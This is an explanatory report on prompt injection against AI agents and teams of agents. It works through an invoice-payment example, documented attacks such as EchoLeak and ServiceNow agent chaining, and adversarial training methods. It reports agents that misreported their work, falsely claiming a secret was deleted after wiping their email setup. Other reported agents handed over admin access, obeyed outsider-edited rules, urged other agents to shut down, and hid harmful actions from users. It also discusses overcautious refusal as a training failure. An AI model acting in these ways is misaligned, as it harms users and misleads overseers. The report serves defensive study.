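# Protecting AI agents, and teams of AI agents, from manipulation by outsiders

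## What AI agents are and how an outsider can influence them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal someone set. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching a company's records, sending an email or making a payment. Companies use agents because a language model can work out what an untidy request calls for, whereas older software needed a form with fixed fields. This flexibility also creates a security problem, because an agent acts on the text it reads, and much of that text comes from people outside the company, a few of whom want the agent to act for them instead.

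Security researchers call the main form of the problem prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. They have known about it since 2022 and have found ways to reduce it, but not to prevent it completely.

### How an agent works

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model that plans and chooses actions, a memory that holds knowledge and records of earlier actions, and tools that fetch information or change something. The tools connect the agent to its environment, which may be a mailbox, a database or the whole web. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly, as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

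*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, one long text containing the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes, and the model generates new tokens one at a time. These form either a final reply or a request to call a tool. For a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and feeds the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

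Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an email the agent opened at its third step is still part of the model's input at its fortieth. When a long task approaches the limit on how much text fits (the context window), Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. Some agents also write notes to a file and load them again later, as Anthropic describes, so material from outside can remain after the task in which the agent first read it ends.

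### Why there is no firm line between instructions and data

The software marks who wrote each part of the prompt. Every item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant (the model itself). Tool results also have a label, which is supposed to mean that the model should use the material without obeying any instructions in it. But the label is just more text in the same stream. Training makes a model likely to respect the label, but nothing in the loop forces it to.

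*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older weakness in databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In a SQL injection, an attacker types SQL code into something like a name field, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no separate channel for untrusted input, because all it does with any input is predict the next token. David C concludes that people may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

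That argument rests on how the models are built, and it leaves open how close training can come to a real boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for such a boundary inside the models. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role label in turn, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe gave the passages from one role an average probability of 85% of belonging to that role. The average was 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with a single wrong label around the whole conversation. So the model's internal record of who had written a passage depended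 on the passage's style, and the label had almost no effect.

The researchers ran the gardening conversation on one small open model, but they report the same pattern in others. Attacks also succeeded more often when the probe measured more confusion about roles. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

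Models do resist plain attacks, though. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction to upload a secret file. Across 100 attempts, most of the models uploaded the file between 0 and 2% of the time, and one small model did so 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of this resistance comes from models having memorised what common attacks look like. If so, it would help much less against unfamiliar attacks.

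### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term prompt injection dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that a competing instruction in the text to be translated could make GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, abandon a translation task. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that people were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed, and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". Willison hoped at first for a remedy like the parameterised query, with separate inputs for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to build on current models.

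Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives through the input meant for the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, and needs no access to the system. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They observed that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter types nothing unusual and may never see the line.

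Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the two overlap. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's safeguards, for instance to obtain advice that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the action the attacker wants may look ordinary, since agents routinely send emails and edit records. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little here, because whether changing a supplier's account number is theft depends on who asked for the change. The overlap consists of jailbreaks in which the user's text imitates a role with more authority, such as the system's own instructions. Ye and colleagues count those as prompt injection too.

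### Agents in teams

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated work. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, defines them by the interaction between agents, so the agents may all run on the same underlying model.

Teams of agents commonly have a coordinator, which engineers often call an orchestrator. It divides a task among specialist agents and combines their results. It assigns the work by delegation, in which one agent gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. One reason to build a team is to save room in the context window. Anthropic describes specialists that may use tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The coordinator therefore works from the summary and may never receive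 the original text.

Two open standards now carry much of this traffic. One, the Model Context Protocol, connects an agent to its tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connection that developers otherwise had to write for each data source. Anthropic donated the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. At the time, the project reported over 97 million downloads a month of its software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026 it reported close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

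The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks to that agent without a person arranging the handover. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, some of which span more than one company.

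### The invoice team

A company might pay its suppliers through five agents. The mail reader opens messages sent to the accounts department and reports what the senders request. The supplier-records agent can read and edit the company's supplier database, including suppliers' bank details. The compliance checker compares a proposed change or payment with the company's rules and approves or rejects it. The payment agent can move money out of the company's bank account. The coordinator assigns the work and combines the answers. All five agents share a memory of open cases.

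A company receives an email in the name of a supplier it has used for years. The sender says the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to record the new details before the next invoice is due. The team can't just refuse, because suppliers do change banks, but if the email is forged, the next payment will go to a thief.

The fraud is much older than AI agents. In what police call business email compromise, criminals pose as a business contact by email or take over the contact's account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. That figure doesn't separate out cases in which an AI agent handled the mail.

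A forged email could carry a planted instruction, such as one telling the agents to skip a check, or it could contain only a false account number and a plausible story. Kim and colleagues treat the second case as a separate type of attack, malicious data injection. Their examples include an attacker supplying the values for a sensitive financial setting. In practice the two types overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use on staff. A filter that screens incoming text then has to detect lies, often without the facts needed to identify them.

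### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can start from. An external attacker, such as the sender of the forged email, controls content or services outside the system. A user-level attacker, such as an employee allowed to give the coordinator tasks, works through an interface they have permission to use. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure attacker controls a component that the others depend on, such as the coordinator, the shared memory or the monitoring system.

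Most of what follows concerns the external attacker. This position is the easiest to get into, since anyone who can email the company is already in it. Kim and colleagues, who use a similar scheme, call it the most constrained position and also a highly realistic one.

An attacker can move beyond these starting points. If the mail reader acts on an instruction planted in the email, it becomes a compromised agent, meaning one that is under an outsider's influence, through a planted instruction or otherwise. The other four agents then face much the same threat as if the attacker had controlled a member of the team from the beginning. Defences against rogue members therefore matter even to a company that is only worried about attacks by email. Attackers in the same position can also do different amounts of damage because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they differ in what they can alter and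 what authority they can reach. A compromised agent that can only write summaries is a smaller problem than one that can make payments, although its summaries can still do harm if someone acts on them.

### The confused deputy

Part of this problem was known in computer security as the "confused deputy" decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could give Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, the name of a file in which to write debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission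 to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had run as written, and no one had broken into anything. In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to specify which it was using for a given action. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else leads it to use on their behalf. Hardy's solution was to tie permission to the request. The customer would pass the compiler a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no token for it.

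The supplier-records agent is in the compiler's position. The company authorised it to edit bank details, and whoever sends the forged email gets to use that authority. This doesn't require a disguised instruction, so the idea of a confused deputy covers the false account number as well as the planted instruction. David C thinks this idea is a better guide than the comparison with SQL injection. But while engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because any text it reads may change what it does. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and to consider keeping language models out of any system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

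OpenAI uses a method from older security work to see where damage is possible. It looks for a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both, and so can do little with an agent that reads strangers' email but can only sort it into folders, or with one that makes payments but reads nothing an outsider could have written.

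In the invoice team, the source and the harmful capability belong to different agents. The mail reader takes in the outsider's text but can't move money, and the payment agent moves money but never opens the mail. The coordinator passes the mail reader's findings to the payment agent, so the team as a whole has the combination an attacker needs, even though each agent seems fairly safe on its own.

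### What needs protecting

Money is the obvious thing to protect here, and agents other than the payment agent can cause its loss. Once the supplier-records agent has saved a false account number, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, even if the payment agent works correctly.

The company also has confidential data, such as suppliers' bank details, negotiated prices and internal mail. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that if an assistant can read email, look up personal data and send email, a planted instruction could make it send out the information it finds. For the invoice team, sending any outgoing message is therefore a harmful capability, even if the message is a polite reply to the supplier.

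An outsider can also compromise the integrity of decisions. The compliance checker's approval is reliable only if it rests on true information. Greshake and colleagues described models that give wrong summaries at an attacker's direction, in the same confident tone as correct ones. If the mail reader falsely reports that the supplier has confirmed the change by telephone, the checker may apply every rule correctly and still approve a theft, and a manager who reads the case file afterwards would see nothing wrong.

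The last is availability, which means that the team keeps working. An attacker might want only to stop it, for example by sending mail that leaves the agents unable to finish a case. The company can do the same damage itself if its defences are too strict. If the team rejects every change of bank details, it blocks the forged email, but it also blocks the request from a supplier who really has changed banks and is waiting to be paid.

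## Recorded cases of manipulated agents

Public reports of manipulated agents rest on three kinds of evidence. Researchers demonstrate attacks on real products, usually with test accounts, and report them to the vendor. Security companies find instructions planted on websites or in files, mostly without learning whether any agent obeyed them. Victims may also confirm losses, but such confirmations are much harder to find than the other two kinds of evidence, which are plentiful. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, and a planted instruction shows that somebody tried one, but neither shows that anyone was harmed.

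### Demonstrations on commercial products

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and documents to answer employees' questions. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed that one crafted email from an outsider could make Copilot send out data from its context window. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe it as a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning that the employee did not have to click on anything for the attack to work. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft already used to catch injected prompts.

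Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to do anything, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft says that attackers did not get at users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft is probably the only party that could check this, but it has an interest in the answer.

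Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes EchoLeak as an extension of a problem researchers had already found in about a dozen products, although news reports presented the attack as the first of its kind. These products all combined access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* reported another case, in which crafted content in a project could make Amazon's coding agent Kiro leak sensitive data once the user had opened the project and sent the agent a message.

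A demonstration on ServiceNow's software is closer to the invoice team because it involved several agents. Companies use ServiceNow to handle internal requests, which employees submit as tickets. By default, its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work even if no administrator has put them in a common workflow. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created an account that couldn't read other people's tickets and used it to submit one containing a planted instruction. An agent was then asked, from an administrator's account, to categorize that ticket. The agent enlisted a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's.

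The agents could do this because they normally act with the authority of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. This is the same kind of confused deputy mistake that Hardy's compiler made, except that here a second agent helped. In other tests Costello got the agents to send records out by email and to give an ordinary user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

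ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello agreed but found this alarming, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". Microsoft had fixed Copilot for everyone, but ServiceNow's customers had to find and change the risky settings themselves. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

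### Six agents in a shared workspace

Costello and Aim Labs each targeted a particular product, while Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up a group of six agents to test. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine and an email account, and talked with people and other agents on the chat service Discord. The team put no restrictions on the agents' tools, and the agents could edit the files that held their own instructions. The team invited twenty AI researchers to find out what would go wrong. Over two weeks, they interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary correspondents and sometimes as attackers.

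The agents' instructions named their owners, but the agents also did most of what other people asked, provided the request did not look harmful. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine. Another refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with the owner's bank details. The refusal seems to have depended on how the request sounded, since both requests would have revealed the number.

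Agents were also vulnerable to impersonation. One agent recognized an impostor using its owner's display name and refused to cooperate. It later accepted the same impostor in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier exchange, then deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

In the case nearest to indirect prompt injection, an agent stored in its memory a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. The outsider later added rules, and the agent followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked, so a single bad document could have influenced more than one agent.

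Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One agreed to delete an email containing a non-owner's secret. It had no tool for deleting mail, so it wiped its own email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox and had to reinstall the email software by hand. A company could easily miss a failure like this if the agent's report is the only record of what happened.

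Shapira and colleagues also describe a fair number of attempts that the agents resisted. The agents refused to pass disguised instructions on to other agents, to forge the sender of an email, and to alter stored messages. In one unplanned exchange, an agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering, and the two agreed to be more careful. Their caution could be shallow, though. When a researcher falsely claimed that someone had hijacked the owner's accounts, two agents checked by messaging the owner's Discord account. They correctly concluded that the claim was false, but the check would have failed if it had been true, because the hijacker would have been using that account.

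The study by Shapira and colleagues shows that naming an owner in an agent's instructions did not reliably keep other people from directing it. It does not give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for counterexamples and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would, and the software was at an early stage and often broke down even when no one was attacking it.

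### How far documented attacks go

An attack can stop at one bad answer, or it can stay in an agent's memory and spread. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, tried to measure this by collecting 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages:

1. getting the planted instruction into the model's context
2. overcoming the model's safeguards
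3. finding out what the system can reach
4. persisting, for example in memory
5. receiving new orders from the attacker
6. spreading to other systems or users
7. doing the harm the attacker wanted

Brodt and colleagues report that at least 21 of the 36 passed through four or more stages, although their table adds up to 22. None passed through more than five. Almost every attack in the collection includes entry, overcoming safeguards and some final harm, so reaching four generally means only one more stage, in which the attack persisted or spread. That stage is still serious. For example, an instruction that stays in the invoice team's shared memory could affect next month's payments after everyone has forgotten the email.

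| Period | Cases collected | Four or more stages | Attacks that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

Brodt and colleagues take these figures as evidence that attacks have become more elaborate. The change from 2023 is clear, but that year has only three cases. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the latest period, but in a collection this small, the choice of cases could explain the rise. Researchers also like to publish elaborate attacks, and Brodt and colleagues selected prominent ones.

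The collection documents 21 attacks, but some were demonstrations rather than real events, so the count does not measure the number of victims. Even an entry in which money changed hands may not describe a theft. In November 2024, people persuaded an agent called Freysa to transfer its funds, but they were taking part in a public contest whose goal was to get the agent to release the prize money.

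### Planted instructions in circulation

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to find out what attacks people other than researchers were trying, and published the results in April 2026. Each of the archive's monthly snapshots contains two to three billion pages. Google first searched for phrases typical of known attacks. This search alone would have been badly misleading, because most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked what was left.

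Many of the real manipulation attempts were fairly harmless. Site owners played pranks on AI assistants, asked them to include extra context in a summary, promoted their own businesses or told agents to stay away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages that told an assistant to delete the user's files. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individuals, and saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

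Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many thousands. The search could miss unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and all private email, the channel that matters most to the invoice team.

A month earlier, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published a more worrying account based on the company's own monitoring data. It described 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing planted instructions, and concluded that attackers were actively using them. In the largest group of detections, 28.6%, the aim was only to make a model produce irrelevant output. The aim was to destroy data in another 14.2%, to push a site up in AI recommendations in 8.1%, to stop AI systems from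 processing a page in 8.1%, and to trigger unauthorised payments in 6.2%. Attackers used one pair of sites to try to get $5,000 sent to an account they controlled. Unit 42 gave no total, so these shares can't be converted into numbers of attacks.

Unit 42 rated the severity of each planted instruction by the harm it would do if an agent obeyed, because it had little information about which ones worked. An order to delete a database therefore counts as critical even on a hobby site that no agent with access to a database may ever visit. This explains much of the difference in tone between Unit 42 and Google, which looked at similar orders and thought them unlikely to succeed.

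The two reports agree more closely on technique. About 85% of Unit 42's detections relied on social engineering, such as posing as an authority, and nearly 38% of the instructions were in plain view on the page. One exception was a scam advertisement, first reported by Unit 42 in December 2025, that contained 24 separate attempts to make an automated ad checker approve it. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, and knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use.

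By July 2026 there was better evidence that some attacks were organised. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two live campaigns. One used a fake software documentation site with hidden text telling agents to buy a $3 licence. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and tried to make agents recommend the fake site as the real one. Zscaler traced the licence scam to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The account had ten projects that led to similar websites. Unit 42 had already reported one of those websites, a supposed running blog, in March, so at least one operator had kept going for months. The two companies' findings also partly overlap, and adding them together would count at least one site twice.

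In April, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which suggested shared tools, but no sophisticated coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for using indirect prompt injection against agents. Such tools could matter even if the attacks stay crude, because they would let large numbers of people with little skill try them.

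People now plant instructions for purposes other than fraud. In September 2026 a Russia-aligned hacking group put an instruction in a malicious script to interfere with the AI systems that defenders use to analyse code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026).

In December, Alibaba Cloud, a large technology company, was sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain the agents' operating instructions and data from users' machines, as part of its measures against abuse. It said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Trusting only content from established suppliers would not have protected a company against this.

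### Why the number of victims is unknown

The Zscaler payment scam shows how hard it is to confirm that a planted instruction caused a loss. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 models, and 4 of them made the payment, though no real money was involved. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media notes that none matched the small amount the site asked for. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent had been tricked, because the site showed human visitors the same request. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor says that the campaigns caused financial losses (OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026)), but Zscaler's own report identifies no victim.

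Some cases may have gone unnoticed or unreported. An attack like EchoLeak shows the employee no sign that it is happening, and an agent can report success when it has failed. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media that the scam's low prices may have been meant to avoid suspicion. Companies that do notice an attack may prefer not to disclose it.

Nobody can calculate a rate from the public cases either, because that would require knowing how many agents are in use, how often they read material from outsiders, and how many of the resulting failures people detected. Google and Unit 42 counted what was on web pages but did not measure how many agents read those pages or what the agents did next.

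Fraud figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center don't show how often agents are manipulated into paying thieves, because a company whose agents had done so would probably report it as ordinary business email compromise.

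## Training models to resist planted instructions

The labels in an agent's prompt are only text, but a developer can train a model to take them into account. The developer decides whose instructions take priority, then trains the model on tasks that contain planted, competing instructions. Newer models mostly resist more attacks than older ones, though no published test shows a model that resists all of them.

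### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "instruction hierarchy" for a ranking of instruction sources by authority. The operator, the company that set up the agent, has the most authority, followed by the user. Retrieved content, such as an email or a web page, has none.

An agent can't just ignore retrieved content, because it usually needs that content to do its job. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable rule: what the agent reads may supply data for a goal the user has authorised, but may not authorise a new goal.

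In the invoice team, the company's instructions might forbid changing bank details without the compliance checker's approval. If an employee tells the coordinator to skip the check once, the company's rule takes precedence. If an email asks for the same thing, the mail reader should report the sender's request and do nothing else.

### How the training works

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it. In the usual procedure, which He and colleagues describe and carry out on open models, the developer first builds a set of simulated tasks in an artificial environment with working tools. Each task pairs something a user wants with something an attacker wants. Their study used 560 such pairs. A second model then plays the attacker, writing planted instructions and keeping the ones that the agent obeys. Finally, the developer puts those instructions into the material the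 agent reads and trains the agent to do the user's task anyway.

There are two common ways to do the last step. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the agent did on a clean copy of the task and trains it to take the same actions when the planted instruction is present. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task many times, and the training makes the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. He and colleagues give the score as

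reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. The agent earns the reward only by finishing the user's task and leaving the attacker's alone. Clean tasks are mixed in, and on those the reward is just U.

OpenAI does this on a much larger scale with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it disclosed in July 2026. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a goal such as uploading sensitive data to an outside server, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI says training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. It then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest test of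 direct injection.

### Why refusing is not enough

Refusing works against a jailbreak, but an agent that stops at every planted instruction also abandons its user's legitimate task. If the developer rewarded a mail-reading agent only for not obeying the attacker, with a score of 1 − A, the agent could earn the maximum score by stopping work whenever it opened an email, leaving the company's staff to read the mail themselves.

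Multiplying by U removes that reward for giving up but doesn't fully solve the problem. He et al. tested their agents on 97 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. An agent running on the small model Llama-8B finished 40% of the tasks before training, 30% after reinforcement learning on one collection of attacks, and 15% after supervised fine-tuning on the same collection. On another small model, Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 62% to 55% after reinforcement learning and to 49% after supervised fine-tuning.

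He and colleagues suggest that a single score for the whole task gives the agent too little information. An agent that ignores the planted instruction but quits early gets zero, as does one that sends money to the attacker, so the training doesn't directly show which step went wrong.

Their remedy scores each token the agent writes. The developer knows during training exactly which text is planted, so the method can calculate how likely the same model would have been to write that token under two opposite orders:

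token score = log [ P(token, if told to ignore the planted text) / P(token, if told to obey it) ]

A positive score marks a token that serves the user's task, and a negative score one that serves the attacker's. The training makes positively scored tokens more likely. The agent also learns to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. With these additions and a more varied collection of attacks, the Qwen agent finished 65% of the ordinary tasks and the Llama agent 41%. Those are gains of three tasks and one task over the untrained agents, which suggests that the training no longer reduced performance on ordinary tasks in this test.

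### Why more attacks can produce a worse defence

He et al. used two existing automated attackers to test whether an attacker that succeeds more often provides better training material. Against Qwen3-4B, one attacker succeeded at least once on 33% of the training tasks and supplied 4,282 successful attacks. The other succeeded on 69% and supplied 7,132.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the agent on each collection, then tested each copy against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. One attack used fixed text. The other two were adaptive, with text revised in response to what the agent did, over up to about 250 tries per task. After reinforcement learning, the worst-case rate, meaning the highest success rate among the three attacks, was 27.5% for the agent trained on 4,282 attacks and 47.5% for the one trained on 7,132.

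He and colleagues think the larger collection contained the same few tricks in many different wordings. An automated attacker is rewarded when its attacks succeed, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward does little to push it towards another. Existing methods also reward varied text, but the attacker can earn that reward by rephrasing the same trick. Training a model on thousands of versions of one trick may therefore fix one weakness and leave others. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models resist plain attacks partly because they have memorised what common ones look like.

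PIPETTE rewards the attacker for varying its methods. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and a statistical technique reduces the descriptions to a short list of recurring elements. The attacker earns extra reward for a successful attack that the current list doesn't account for. The researchers rebuild the list regularly, so the attacker gets no extra reward for repeating an earlier discovery.

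The table gives the worst-case rates for the agents trained on each collection.

| Model and training method | Smaller collection | Larger collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

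PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in every row, but the evidence that it beats the larger of the two older collections is weaker. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gap in the first row is eight tasks. The gaps in the other rows are only one or two tasks, and one of them is in the opposite direction. Chance could explain much of this. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of variety from the effect of number, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three on both models, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. A fairer test would cut all the collections to the same size.

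He and colleagues also tested the complete method, with the token scores and the reasoning checks, on bigger models. Under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, it cut the success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 70% to 5%, compared with 30% for an earlier adversarial training method. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to rank instructions using its instruction hierarchy, but the attack still had a 92.5% success rate with a couple of hundred tries. The complete method reduced that to 10%. The attacker in these tests was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

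*SecPO* (2026) reports similar progress with a different training method. Adaptive attacks succeeded nearly ten times less often against its version of Qwen3.6-27B than against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier hardened model, and the successful attacks took more tries and cost more on average. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time on a separate benchmark of 1,838 scenarios.

### A public competition

Developers' automated attackers may share blind spots with the models they help train, so people competing for prize money are a useful check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition in which 464 participants competed for $40,000. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and with British and American government institutes.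 Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded.

An attempt was one try at one model in one scenario. Each scenario specified a harmful action close to the agent's ordinary work, such as marking an urgent email as read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take that action and leave no sign of the attack in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply, although nine scenarios used only one of these checks. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read the reply and not the long log of tool calls behind it. If the supplier-records agent changes an account number and says so, an employee has a chance to reverse the change before the next payment.

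The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents took the harmful action more often than this, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also hid the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

Even when few attempts succeeded, a model could still be broken in many scenarios. In the final results, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When the researchers reran attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the attacks worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

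General ability did not explain the differences in resistance very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between ability and resistance, too weak to rule out chance. They think the developer's training matters more. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist injection but still did worse than the Claude and GPT models. According to He and colleagues, the SecAlign method used templated or hand-written attacks, which may have been too narrow a range to train on.

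Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew the exact action to cause. A stranger writing to the accounts department would have to guess at both. The results don't cover an attacker who builds up to a request over several messages.

Even so, "upper bound" is a bit strong, because the rates average over beginners, experts and first drafts. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with inside information could well succeed more often than the average, and a company has more reason to worry about that person than about the typical contestant.

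### Results for newer models

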